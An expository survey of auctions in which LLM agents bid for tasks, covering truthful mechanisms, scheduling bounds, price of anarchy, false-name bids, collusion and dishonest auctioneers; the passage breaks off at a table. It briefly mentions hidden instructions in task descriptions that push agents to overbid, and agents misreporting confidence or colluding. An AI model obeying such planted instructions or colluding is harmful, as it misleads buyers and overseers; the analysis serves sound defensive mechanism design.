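# Manipulation and instability in auctions where AI agents bid for tasks

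## How auctions assign tasks to AI agents

In a task auction, agents bid for the right to do a piece of work, and a stated rule determines the winner and the payment. Most of the agents in recent proposals are LLM agents, which are large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that act through tools, for instance by running code, searching the web or spending money. A bid may be a price, a stated chance of success, a short plan of the work, or a mixture of these. The auctioneer, who collects the bids and applies the rule, may be the buyer of the work or a platform between buyers and agents.

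The usual alternative to an auction is a router, a central program that predicts which model will handle a request best and sends the request there. A router needs current information about every model. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gets harder as the pool grows beyond the well-known providers. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the router's operator also bears the consequences of a bad answer, while the provider knows more about what its model can do. In an auction, the bidders make the estimates instead. That is an improvement only if they estimate well and report their estimates truthfully, and there are reasons to doubt both.

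### The Contract Net Protocol

Bidding for tasks is older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to share work without a central controller. Its example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maintains a map of vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some nodes (individual computers) can process signals but have no sensors, while others have sensors but little processing power. The nodes find each other by exchanging messages that resemble the steps of awarding a contract.

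The process begins when node 25, which needs signal data and is therefore the manager of that task, broadcasts an announcement with four slots. One briefly describes the task and gives node 25's position. Another limits bidding to nodes that have sensors and are in area A. A third requires each bid to include the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The last gives a deadline.

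Each sensor node then ranks the announcements it has received, in this case by distance to the manager, because a nearby manager is easier to communicate with. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, the node sends that manager a bid. Node 42's bid lists its position and its three sensors, two of type S and one of type T.

Node 25 compares the bids and tries to choose a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Its award to node 42 specifies the two type S sensors that node 42 must use. Node 42 is now the contractor and carries out the task. It may also split the task up and announce the parts, which makes it the manager for those parts. It can send interim reports while it works, and it delivers the result in a final report.

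In Smith's protocol, a bid describes a node's equipment, and no money changes hands. Because the nodes all serve one system, the protocol has no defence against a node that lies about its sensors. Bids are binding, and a node that wins several tasks at once queues them in order of receipt. But the protocol sets no penalty for failing to deliver, so an agent with its own interests could bid for everything and finish only the tasks that suited it. A 1995 extension added a fee, fixed in advance, for contractors that withdraw. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) raises a further problem with language models, whose proposals are harder to evaluate. A node either has a sensor or lacks it, whereas a model's skill is a matter of degree and its performance varies by chance.

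### Auction formats

Agents with different owners need a reason to do one another's work, usually payment. Suppose a buyer wants one task done and three agents could do it equally well: A at a cost of 30, B at 40 and C at 55. It is best for A to do the work because its cost is lowest. The buyer does not know these costs, so it holds a reverse auction, in which sellers compete and the lowest suitable bid wins. Governments also use reverse auctions. *G-1 Definition*, a US procurement text, describes an online version in which anonymous sellers bid the price down until the auction ends.

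In a first-price auction, the winner is paid its own bid. If A bids its true cost of 30, it wins but earns nothing, so it has a reason to ask for more. Bidding less favourably than one's true value or cost to keep a profit is called bid shading. If A knew that B would bid 40, it could bid 39 and earn 9, but A has to guess. If A asks for 45 and B asks for 43, B wins, and the work costs B 40 when it would have cost A only 30. But a bidder that stays above its own cost can never lose money, whatever the others do, as *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) notes.

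In a second-price auction, the lowest bid still wins, but the winner receives the amount of the lowest losing bid. If all three agents bid their costs, A wins and receives 40, for a profit of 10. A would not increase its profit by bidding 35, because B's bid sets the payment, and it would lose the task by bidding 45. If B bid 25, it would win but receive only 30 for a task that costs it 40, losing 10. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when no single bidder can gain by misreporting its cost, whatever the others do. The second-price rule is strategy-proof under certain conditions.

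The VCG mechanism, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, extends the idea to several items or tasks. Each winner's payment reflects its effect on everyone else. If the buyer had two such tasks and each agent could take only one, A and B would win and each would receive 55, because if either were absent, C would have to do its task instead.

A has to trust the platform about the figure of 40, because the payment under a second-price rule depends on another agent's bid. Under a first-price rule, the winner can check the payment against its own bid. Trivedi and colleagues count the need to trust the platform in second-price auctions among the reasons to prefer first-price ones.

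Auctions also differ in who sees the bids. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) distinguishes open auctions, in which all participants see one another's bids, from the sealed bids that are common in public procurement. If A, B and C bid openly while the price falls, C drops out at 55 and B at 40, and A wins at about 40, much as it would under a sealed second-price rule. In the open auction, however, bidders see their rivals' bids before the auction ends, so they can use bids to learn about each other or to mislead.

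So far the three agents have been equally good, but real agents rarely are. Chen and colleagues ask each provider to report its cost and the chance that the buyer will accept its answer. They rank providers by the value of the task times that chance, minus the cost. Suppose the task is worth 100 and the chances are 60% for A, 90% for B and 95% for C. The scores are 30, 50 and 40, so B wins even though A is cheaper. A could try to raise its score to 70 by claiming that the buyer is certain to accept its answer.

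To remove the temptation, Chen and colleagues pay by result. The winner receives the task's full value if an evaluator accepts its answer and nothing if not, minus the runner-up's score in either case. If A bluffed its way past B, it would receive 50 on success and owe 50 on failure. At its true success rate of 60%, its expected payment would be 10, less than the 30 the work costs it. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues assume the buyer publicly fixes the evaluator beforehand and cannot change it after seeing the bids.

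*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform that estimates each provider's quality from the scores of its answers, rather than asking the provider. The platform tries every provider once, updates its estimates as more answers are scored, and lets the providers that might still meet a quality threshold compete on price.

### The order book

Unlike these auctions, which all end, an order book stays open throughout trading. It is a visible, constantly updated list of standing offers to buy and sell in a continuous market, and it is the most common arrangement in modern financial markets. Suppose sellers offer an hour of computing time at 30, 40 and 55, and a buyer bids 25. Nothing matches, so all four orders stay in the book. When another buyer arrives who will pay up to 42, the exchange immediately matches that order with the lowest offer, 30. If two sellers had asked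 for 30, the one who asked earlier would have traded first. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) calls this rule price-time priority and proves that, together with two other conditions, it leaves no discretion, so the same orders must always produce the same trades.

Everyone can see a resting order in an order book, and the trader who placed it can cancel it at any time, as *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact* describes. An offer can therefore change what others believe about supply and demand and then disappear before anyone accepts it, whereas a bid in Smith's network bound the node that made it.

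Among designs for AI agents, *IEMAS* (2026) comes fairly close to an order book. Clients submit bids for their tasks and agents submit asks for their limited capacity, though the auctioneer matches them in periodic rounds rather than continuously.

### Auctions inside one system

Recent designs differ a good deal in what a bidder stands to gain. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, use an auction as an internal part of a single system. A planning model breaks a question into a few steps. For each step, the platform asks every eligible model to rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that it can do the step correctly. All six models that Zhou and colleagues examined stated more confidence than their results justified. The platform therefore corrects the number, using records of how often models succeeded at each level of stated confidence. It then computes the bid itself:

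bid = p^γ − β × C

Here p is the corrected confidence, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the differences among highly confident models. C is a cost between 0 and 1 that combines the model's price and its speed, and β sets how much cost matters. The model with the highest bid gets the step. For example, suppose γ = 1, an expensive model has p = 0.90 and C = 1, and a cheap one has p = 0.85 and C = 0.2. When β is 0.1, they bid 0.80 and 0.83, so the cheap model gets the step, but when β is 0.001, the value used for the main results, the expensive model gets it.

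The auction pays nobody, so no bidder seeks a profit. It can still assign tasks badly if agents are poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated chances of success don't match how often they succeed. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, the best single model scored 53.3%. The auction scored 49.3% with uncorrected confidence, because it gave work to models that were confidently wrong, and 55.3% with corrected confidence. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the correction raised the score from 90.0% to 93.3%, a difference of only one answer out of 30.

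*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid by submitting short plans. Other agents help score each plan's value, and the system estimates the plan's cost from its length and the agent's price. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner may then revise their plans, using past wins and losses as a guide. The system relied on the largest model 52% less and cut total cost by 35%, while solving slightly more tasks than the largest model did alone. By the standard of *MarketBench* (2026), this is not a literal market, because the agents do not price their own costs and chances of success.

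### Auctions between owners

In other proposals the agents have different owners and keep what they earn. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system modelled on the auctions that sell online advertising space while a web page loads. A user states a goal, such as an urgent business trip to Beijing on a budget of $3,000. The exchange sends the goal to "hubs", which each manage a team of agents and offer competing packages. It scores the packages on price, quality, time and risk, picks a winner and sets the payment using a version of the second-price rule based on the combined score. The winning hub may hold another auction among its own agents to staff the job. If there are too few bidders, the exchange assigns the work directly at a standard price.

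Yang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but their simulation assumes that every agent reports its abilities honestly. The simulation therefore cannot show how the exchange would perform if an agent lied about its abilities.

Two designs from Google DeepMind make agents pay for the right to work. In the "agentic market" that Trivedi and colleagues study, agents bid for each user request. The highest bidder pays the platform, then collects a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. If the reward is 100 and success is certain, the request is worth 70 to A, 60 to B and 45 to C. Under a second-price rule, A wins, pays 60, spends 30 on the work and keeps 10, as it did in the reverse auction.

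*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) extends task auctions to jobs with several steps. Each agent buys the half-finished task from the one before, works on it and auctions the result to the next, until the last agent collects the reward. An agent that buys at 20, spends 5 and sells at 45 makes a profit of 20. Agents early in the chain profit from careful work because it raises the price later agents will offer.

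In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose auctions for economies whose agents act for different people and organisations. The agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and high-priority slots for running tasks. Each user's agent would start with the same amount of a virtual currency, an idea the paper takes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result would count as fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly with the same budget. Equal budgets also reward anyone who can pose as many users, which is called a Sybil attack or, when the invented identities bid, false-name bidding. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person.

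The possible manipulations depend on ownership, because a manipulator needs both something to gain and control over some part of the process. In Agora, the models control only one number, which the platform then corrects, and they gain nothing by winning. Bidders have no profit to protect by shading their bids and no rival owners to fix prices with, and the auctioneer has no payments to skim. The remaining risks are error and outside interference.

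These auctions would work differently if competing companies ran the agents, and some commercial marketplaces are already open to agents. In the auction that Alazraki and colleagues built, estimated cost rises with the length of the plan, so a bidder that profited from winning would have a reason to write short plans regardless of how much work it intended to do. Agents scoring a rival's plan would have a reason to give it a low score. Even in Agora, a vendor that earned money from each step would benefit from training its model to state higher confidence, at least until the operator refitted the correction.

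### Five sources of failure

Failures in a task auction can come from five sources. A single bidder may cause one, for example by claiming to be certain of success when it succeeds six times in ten. Several bidders may collude. If B agrees to stay out of the second-price auction, A receives 55 instead of 40, and the two can share the difference. The auctioneer can cheat, for instance by charging the buyer 40, telling A that the best losing bid was 31 and keeping the other 9. An outsider, who neither bids nor runs the auction, might hide instructions in a task description that make the agents reading it bid far too high. Finally, agents can cause a failure through their interaction without ill intent, as when each undercuts the last winning price by a little until the price falls below what the work costs.

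## What auction theory proves about truthful bidding

Most auction theory is about a single bidder that misreports its cost or value. Economists have proved that under some rules a bidder never gains by misreporting. But these truthful rules can be very inefficient if the buyer cares about something other than total cost. In a first-price auction, bidders often gain by misreporting, but there are proven limits on how much value this can destroy.

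### The second-price proof

The three agents, with costs of 30, 40 and 55, bid in a second-price reverse auction. Of its rivals' bids, only the lowest, m, matters to A, whose cost is 30. If A bids below m, it wins, receives m and makes a profit of m − 30. If A bids above m, it loses and earns nothing. A's bid therefore affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives if it wins.

A is better off winning when m is above 30 and losing when m is below 30. Bidding exactly 30 achieves both. The table compares A's profit from bidding 30 with its profit from a lower bid and a higher bid.

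| Lowest rival bid (m) | A bids 20 | A bids 30, its true cost | A bids 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In a reverse auction, overbidding means asking for more than one's cost. It changes the result only when m lies between A's cost and its bid, in which case A loses a task that would have been profitable. Underbidding changes the result only when m lies between A's bid and its cost, in which case A wins a task that costs it more than it receives.

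The same argument works for B with 40 in place of 30, and for C with 55. It doesn't assume that the rivals are truthful or even sensible, because m can be any number. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, add that truthful bidding is the only policy with this property. If A exaggerates even slightly and asks for 31, it gains nothing when it wins, and it loses the task if B asks for 30.50.

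### The VCG payment rule

With several tasks, the VCG mechanism first finds the assignment with the lowest total cost according to the bids. It then pays each winner i

pᵢ = C₋ᵢ − (C − cᵢ)

Here C is the total cost of the chosen assignment, and cᵢ is the part of C that agent i bid for the tasks it was assigned. C₋ᵢ is the lowest total cost at which the other agents could do all the tasks. With one task, A receives 40 − (30 − 30) = 40, as in the second-price auction. For the two identical tasks in the earlier example, A receives 95 − (70 − 30) = 55.

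The rule also works when the tasks differ. Suppose each agent has time for only one task and the costs are as follows.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 50 |

A is the cheapest agent for both tasks but can do only one. The best assignment gives task 1 to B and task 2 to A, at a total cost of 60. Without A, the cheapest assignment would give task 1 to B and task 2 to C, for 90, so A receives 90 − 40 = 50. Without B, C would do task 1 and A would still do task 2, for 75, so B receives 75 − 20 = 55.

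A's profit is 30 and B's is 15, which are the amounts by which each agent's presence lowers the total cost (from 90 to 60 and from 75 to 60). The rule is truthful because an agent's profit equals C₋ᵢ, which it can't influence, minus the total cost of the assignment, counting its own part at its true cost. The agent therefore profits most when that total is lowest, and the mechanism minimizes that total when the agent reports truthfully. If A bid only 5 for task 1, it would win that task and B would move to task 2. A would then receive 90 − 45 = 45 and spend 30, which halves its profit to 15.

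The buyer in this example pays 105 for work that costs 60. VCG finds the cheapest way to do the work, but this doesn't guarantee the buyer the lowest price.

The rule also becomes hard to run as the number of tasks grows. If doing one task makes another cheaper, a bidder may need to state a cost for every possible combination. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos point out in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) that this means 2^m bids for m items, or more than a million for 20 items. Computing the best assignment can also take too long. Nisan and Ronen warn that settling for a merely good assignment to reduce computation usually makes the mechanism untruthful.

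### The cost of truthfulness in scheduling

A buyer who splits a job among several agents may care less about total cost than about when the last part is ready. Nisan and Ronen studied this problem for n machines with different owners. Each owner privately knows how long their machine would need for each task, and that time is the owner's cost. The goal is to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. They asked how close a truthful rule can come to the best possible schedule.

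One truthful rule is to hold a separate second-price auction for each task. The fastest machine gets the task and is paid the second-fastest machine's time. Nisan and Ronen proved that with n machines, the makespan (the time when the last machine finishes) under this rule is at most n times the best possible. This is because the rule minimises the total work, and the total work in the best schedule is at most n times its makespan.

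*Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives a simple example in which the rule comes very close to that limit. Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks, and every task takes 60 minutes on the first machine and 61 on any other. The first machine wins all ten auctions and finishes after 600 minutes. With one task on each machine, all ten would be done in 61 minutes.

Nisan and Ronen proved that even with two machines, an auctioneer can't always spread tasks evenly and also set payments that keep the machines' reports truthful. Suppose machines X and Y each need 60 minutes for any of four tasks, and a truthful rule gives tasks 1 and 2 to X and tasks 3 and 4 to Y. X's payment for a given set of tasks must depend only on Y's report, since otherwise X would report whatever brought the higher payment. At those payments, X does at least as well with tasks 1 and 2 as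 with any other set.

Now suppose that X needs only 1 minute each for tasks 1 and 2, and 61 minutes each for tasks 3 and 4. Tasks 1 and 2 have become more profitable for X, and the others slightly less so. If the rule gave X any other set, X would do better by reporting its old times to get tasks 1 and 2 back. A truthful rule must therefore keep the same assignment, and Y finishes after 120 minutes. If X also took task 3, all the work would be done in 63 minutes. The ratio of these two times approaches 2 as the small differences shrink. A similar argument covers rules that begin with an uneven split.

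So no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a factor below 2, and separate auctions achieve 2 for two machines. For n machines, Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no such rule can beat a factor of n. For two decades the proven lower bound stayed far below that, rising from 2 to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to a bound that grows with the square root of n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proved the full conjecture.

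They used cases in which only two machines can do each task in a reasonable time. They showed that, for any truthful rule with a limited loss, the times can be chosen so that a central machine shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines and the rule gives all of these tasks to the central machine. That machine then needs about n − 1 units of time, although the other machines could have done the tasks in parallel in one unit. Adding a task that only the central machine can do raises the ratio to n.

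Randomization can lower the worst-case factor, but only by about half. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, proved that the factor is still at least (n + 1)/2 when the rule may assign tasks randomly and truthful reporting need only maximize a machine's profit on average. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, reached the same bound by a different method, and so did Li, who also found a rule that attains it for seven or more machines. The bound comes from a similar arrangement of tasks. If the central machine gets each of the n − 1 shared tasks half the time, plus one task of its own, its expected load is 1 + (n − 1)/2, which equals (n + 1)/2. For ten machines, randomization therefore lowers the worst-case factor from 10 to 5.5.

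These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller on ordinary workloads. But it comes from incentives alone, so faster computers would not remove it. Christodoulou and colleagues note that a truthful rule can find the best schedule if task sizes are public and each machine's only private information is its general speed. AI agents with different strengths resemble the harder case, in which each machine has a separate private cost for every task.

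An auctioneer can also pay after the work is done. Nisan and Ronen describe a payment rule for an auctioneer who can observe how long each task took. The rule reimburses each machine for that time and adds a bonus tied to when the whole schedule finishes. Truthful reporting is then the best policy and the schedule is optimal, although finding that schedule may take exponential time.

Requiring truthful bidding doesn't reduce efficiency when the goal is the lowest total cost and the auctioneer can compute the best assignment. When the goal is the earliest finish and the auctioneer must fix the payments before seeing the work, the requirement can make the finish time longer than the best possible by a factor as large as the number of agents.

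### First-price auctions and the price of anarchy

Trivedi and colleagues study a market in which agents bid for user prompts. A prompt's value to an agent is the reward it expects for its answer minus the expected cost of producing that answer. Under a first-price rule, how far below that value an agent should bid depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of bidding strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, given what it knows about the others' likely values.

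Suppose two agents bid for a prompt, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the rival always bids half its value, its bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. An agent with a value of 80 that bids b then wins with probability b/50 and expects a profit of (80 − b) × b/50. This is highest at b = 40, so the best reply to a rival that bids half its value is to do the same. Roughgarden and colleagues show that with n such agents, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value, so ten agents would each bid 90% of their value. Because all the agents lower their bids by the same proportion, the one with the highest value still wins, but it keeps money that would otherwise go to the platform.

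When the agents' values come from different ranges, the agent that values the prompt most can lose a first-price auction. In an example from the economist William Vickrey, which Roughgarden and colleagues retell, one agent's value lies between 0 and 100 and the other's between 0 and 200 (scaled up here from 0 to 1 and 0 to 2). The weaker agent faces tougher competition, so it bids closer to its value. When the prompt is worth 80 to the weaker agent and 100 to the stronger, Roughgarden and colleagues' formulas give bids of about 46 and 43, and the weaker agent wins.

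The price of anarchy measures how bad such losses can get. It is based on the prompt's average value to the agent that wins it in equilibrium, divided by its average value to the agent that values it most. The price of anarchy is the lowest this ratio can be across all equilibria and all possible patterns of values, so a figure near 1 means that little value is lost. The ratio leaves out payments because they only move money between the agents and the platform.

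In a first-price auction of a single item, total welfare in equilibrium is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum, even if the agents' values are correlated. Roughgarden and colleagues give a short proof of a weaker guarantee of 50%. Suppose the item is a prompt worth 100 to the agent that values it most. That agent could always bid 50. If all the other bids are lower, it wins and makes a profit of 50. If another bid is higher, the platform collects more than 50. In equilibrium the agent does at least as well as it would by bidding 50, so its profit and the platform's revenue together average at least 50. Total welfare is the sum of all the agents' profits and the platform's revenue, so it is at least half the maximum. Replacing the bid of 50 with a carefully chosen random bid raises the guarantee to 63%.

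If the agents' values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. Jin and Lu (2022) proved this in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* and showed that the guarantee can't be higher. Their worst case is a market with one agent that always has a high value and many weaker agents that each have little effect. In a simpler example, one agent has a value of 100 and the other has a value anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the second agent wins about 55% of the time when its value is 75.

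Values for the same prompt are rarely independent, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for every model. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the values may be nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt, and prove that the 86.5% guarantee then weakens only gradually. In their data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value on average, and adding a rival's value explained only 5 percentage points more. They acknowledge that this does not establish the condition in their theorem. They also estimated each value by averaging over similar prompts, which may make the prompt look more predictive than it is.

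### Close competitors

Trivedi and colleagues also prove that the guarantee rises when strong agents have close rivals. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the expected top value. The guaranteed share of the best possible welfare is then

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

If α is one half, this comes to about 82%. If the expected top value is 100, at least two agents always value the prompt at 50 or more. In equilibrium the winning bid can't be below 50, because at least one of those two agents would gain by raising its bid a little. No agent bids more than its value, so the winner values the prompt at 50 or more. The general guarantee adds 63% of the other 50, or about 32, for a total of about 82.

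A rival helps less if it is close only on most prompts. If two agents reach 90% of the expected top value on 90% of prompts, the guarantee stays at about 63%. With four such agents it is about 74%, and with 16 it is about 84%.

To compare these limits with a realistic market, Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 of the 112 models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its success rate on the 16 most similar prompts, minus a cost that rose with the model's size. They sorted the prompts into 20 groups. Each simulated bidder had information only on the prompt's group, its own value for the prompt, and its rivals' typical values and bids in that group. A program adjusted the bids repeatedly until they settled near an equilibrium. To search for a bad equilibrium, the program also had each bidder pick the strategy worst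 for welfare among those that earned at least 95% of its best profit.

The table gives welfare as a share of what using the best model for each prompt would have achieved. The last column shows each method's result on the group of prompts where it did worst.

| Method | All prompts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, bad equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
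| Best model for each group | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random choice | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The auction did far better than the 79.9% that the theorem guarantees for this market. Its lead over the router that picks the best model for each group is less meaningful, because each bidder knew its own value for the particular prompt, whereas the router knew only the group. A router with all the bidders' estimates could have picked the best model every time. The test suggests that shading does little harm when agents know their own abilities, but it doesn't show that they do.

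The bad equilibrium lost more welfare in small markets with one dominant model. Among four similar chat models, the winner shaded its bid by 12.3% and the welfare loss was only 0.4%. When one strong general model faced three weaker niche models, the shading rose to 29.1% and the loss to 5.1%. With two general models and two niche ones, the loss was 0.8%.

A platform can create some of this competition itself. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the platform enter its own model, announce that model's value for each prompt and bid exactly that amount. The platform can also exclude weak models before bidding starts. In their simulations, excluding models whose average value was below 60% of the leader's did no harm, but cut-offs above about 70% began to remove models that would have been best on particular prompts. When only the leader in each group could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

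All these figures describe bidders at or near equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues note that agents that are still learning or follow simple rules of thumb could do considerably worse or better. High welfare also doesn't imply high revenue for the platform, and they leave the question of revenue to future work.

### Assumptions behind the results

The second-price proof assumes that A can't influence the lowest rival bid. That is true only if A bids under a single identity and has no side deal with B. The 82% guarantee for first-price auctions also requires the two agents to compete, so it doesn't apply if one owner controls both accounts or if two owners collude.

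The auctioneer has to be honest too. In VCG, it must correctly calculate what would have happened without A. Even under a first-price rule, the agents rely on the platform to pick the highest bid and, in the market for prompts, to pass on the reward.

An agent can bid its true cost only if it knows that cost. A language model may not know in advance how much computing a task will need or whether its answer will be right. Trivedi and colleagues therefore use expected rewards and costs. The mathematics still holds if the agents estimate these values correctly, and experiments can test whether language models do.

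Finally, the basic scheduling model of Nisan and Ronen assumes that a machine that wins a task always carries it out. If it could take the payment and do nothing, its real cost would be close to zero, and a low bid would be no evidence of its ability. Paying by result, as Chen and colleagues propose, reduces this problem if the evaluator is honest. Trivedi and colleagues also assume that an agent profits only from serving the user. An agent that earned extra by placing advertisements in its answers could afford to outbid a better one.

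## Manipulations that truthful auctions do not prevent

A strategy-proof rule guards against a bidder that acts alone, under one name, and lies about its cost. It doesn't by itself protect an auction against false names, collusion, a dishonest auctioneer, misdescribed work or broken contracts. Remedies exist for most of these, but nearly all cost somebody money or make the auction less efficient.

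### False names

Suppose a buyer wants two tasks done. An agent can do both for 8, and a rival offers to do both for 10 but won't do either alone. Under the VCG mechanism, the agent bids 8, wins and receives 10, which is what the work would have cost without the agent.

The agent could instead open two accounts and have each bid 1 for a different task. The two bids total 2, so both accounts win. If either account were absent, the buyer would have to hire the rival for 10. Each account therefore receives

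10 − (2 − 1) = 9

and the agent collects 18 for the same work.

Using two accounts can be profitable even for an agent that should lose. If the agent's true cost is 12 and its rival's is 10, an honest bid loses and the rival receives 12. With two accounts, the agent wins, receives 18 and makes a profit of 6. The buyer pays 18 instead of 12, and the work costs 12 instead of 10.

The trick works because VCG pays each winner its bid plus the amount its presence saves. One account alone saves nothing against the rival's offer, since nobody would do the other task separately. With both accounts, the cost falls from 10 to 2, and removing either would undo the whole saving. VCG therefore credits each account with the full 8, so the buyer pays for the same saving twice. If the job had five parts and five accounts each bid zero, the agent would collect 50.

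*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analyses auctions for goods in which one bidder can bid under several names. It assumes that the auctioneer can't tell which accounts belong together, and that a bidder can invent accounts but can't impersonate a real rival. It proves that when bidders can bid for combinations of goods, no auction rule can always choose the efficient outcome and also make honest bidding under one name the best policy for everyone.

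Their argument also works for tasks. Suppose two separate agents can each do one task for 3, and the rival still asks 10 for the pair. An efficient rule hires the two agents. Either of them would still have won with any bid below 7, so a truthful rule has to pay each about 7 or more. (If it paid less, an honest agent with a cost just under 7 would win and lose money.)

Suppose one agent can do both tasks for 3 each. The rule must pay it at least about 14 to keep it from posing as two agents. But then an agent whose real cost is 6 per task could claim a cost of 3, collect 14 for work that costs it 12, and take the job from a rival who could have done it for 10. Preventing this means giving up either efficiency or honest bidding.

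In some VCG auctions, bidders cannot profit from using false names. Yokoo and colleagues show that this is true if a group of bidders never adds more value when other bidders are present than when they are absent. This condition holds when the items are identical and each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The equivalent for tasks is that each extra task costs an agent at least as much as the one before. Discounts for combinations can break the condition. For example, an agent that must read a large program before it can fix either of two bugs will offer to fix both for little more than the price of one. The bids must also satisfy the condition, so a rival's careless package offer can make false names profitable even if every agent's real costs satisfy it.

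If someone else had offered to do each task separately for 5, the two accounts would have received only 5 each, the same total as one honest account. The attack therefore works only when there is a lack of competition for the separate tasks.

An auctioneer can also refuse to split the job. In a second-price auction for a single task, an extra account never helps its owner, because its bid either changes nothing or lowers the payment. But selling everything as one bundle wastes the skills of agents that are good at only one part. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) introduces an intermediate rule, the LDS protocol, which resists false names without always using a single bundle. In the paper's simulations, it produced more total value than the single bundle did. As the impossibility result requires, it doesn't guarantee the efficient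 outcome. The proof of personhood that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would stop bidders from using several accounts, but someone would have to check every account.

### Collusion

Separate owners can coordinate too, if they trust each other enough. Suppose a buyer holds a second-price reverse auction with a price ceiling of 100, and the only bidders are A, whose cost is 30, and B, whose cost is 40. If they compete, A wins, receives 40 and earns 10. If B agrees to bid 100, A still wins but receives 100 and earns 70. They can split the extra 60 equally by having A pay B 30.

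B has no reason to break its promise during the auction, because A still bids 30 and B could win only by bidding less than that for work that costs it 40. Collusion is harder to sustain in a first-price auction, where A has to ask for nearly 100 itself. If A asks for 99, B could ask for 98, win the task and earn 58. The second-price rule is truthful because a winner's own bid doesn't set its payment, but this also makes collusion easier. The agreement is weakest after the auction, when A has to hand over B's share. If the same agents meet often, they can take turns winning instead.

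Some collusion needs no side payment. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two items sold under VCG, which could be a morning and an evening slot of computing time. One bidder values the morning slot at 10, the evening slot at 9 and both together at 18. The other has the same values with the slots reversed. If both bid honestly, each gets its favourite slot and pays 8, because its presence reduces the value the other bidder gets from 18 for both slots to 10 for one. If both pretend to want only their favourite slot, each still gets that slot but pays nothing, so its profit rises from 2 to 10.

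A bidder that understates its interest in the other's slot gains nothing directly and loses nothing, but it saves the other bidder 8. Each therefore has good reason to lie as long as the other does. False names don't help bidders in this auction, so checking identities would not have protected the seller.

Economists call a rule group-strategy-proof if no group of bidders can misreport in a way that helps at least one member and harms none. One such rule sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from the bidders willing to accept it. If the buyer offers 60 for the task, no bid by A or B can change that price. If the two can pay each other, B might sell its place in the draw to A, but the buyer still pays 60.

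This protection has drawbacks for the buyer. The buyer has to guess a suitable price, since an offer of 25 would attract nobody and 60 is more than it would have paid under competition. The draw is also as likely to pick B as A, although A can do the work for less. And a defence against groups can be very vulnerable to one bidder using false names. If A enters nine accounts and B enters one, A wins nine times in ten.

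A buyer can keep the auction and lower the ceiling. With a ceiling of 50, the agreement between A and B would be worth only 10, but the task would go undone whenever every agent's cost was above 50. A bidder outside the agreement also limits the gain. When C bids its cost of 55, A and B can raise the price by at most 15, unless they bring C in and share the gain with it too. Trivedi and colleagues suggest entering the platform's own model in the auction. That model would act as a bidder that no ring controls.

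### Dishonest auctioneers

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, asked which auctions give the auctioneer no profitable way to cheat unnoticed. In their model, the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rivals. An auction is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

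The second-price auction fails this test. If a bidder offers $100 for an item and the auctioneer charges $99, the bidder can't tell whether someone else really bid $99. In a reverse auction, A likewise couldn't tell whether the platform had understated the best losing bid.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction can't have all three properties in the table if it maximises the seller's revenue. They assume that only winners pay, that bidders' values are independent, and that the bidders look alike to the seller beforehand.

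| Format | Sealed bids, one round | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
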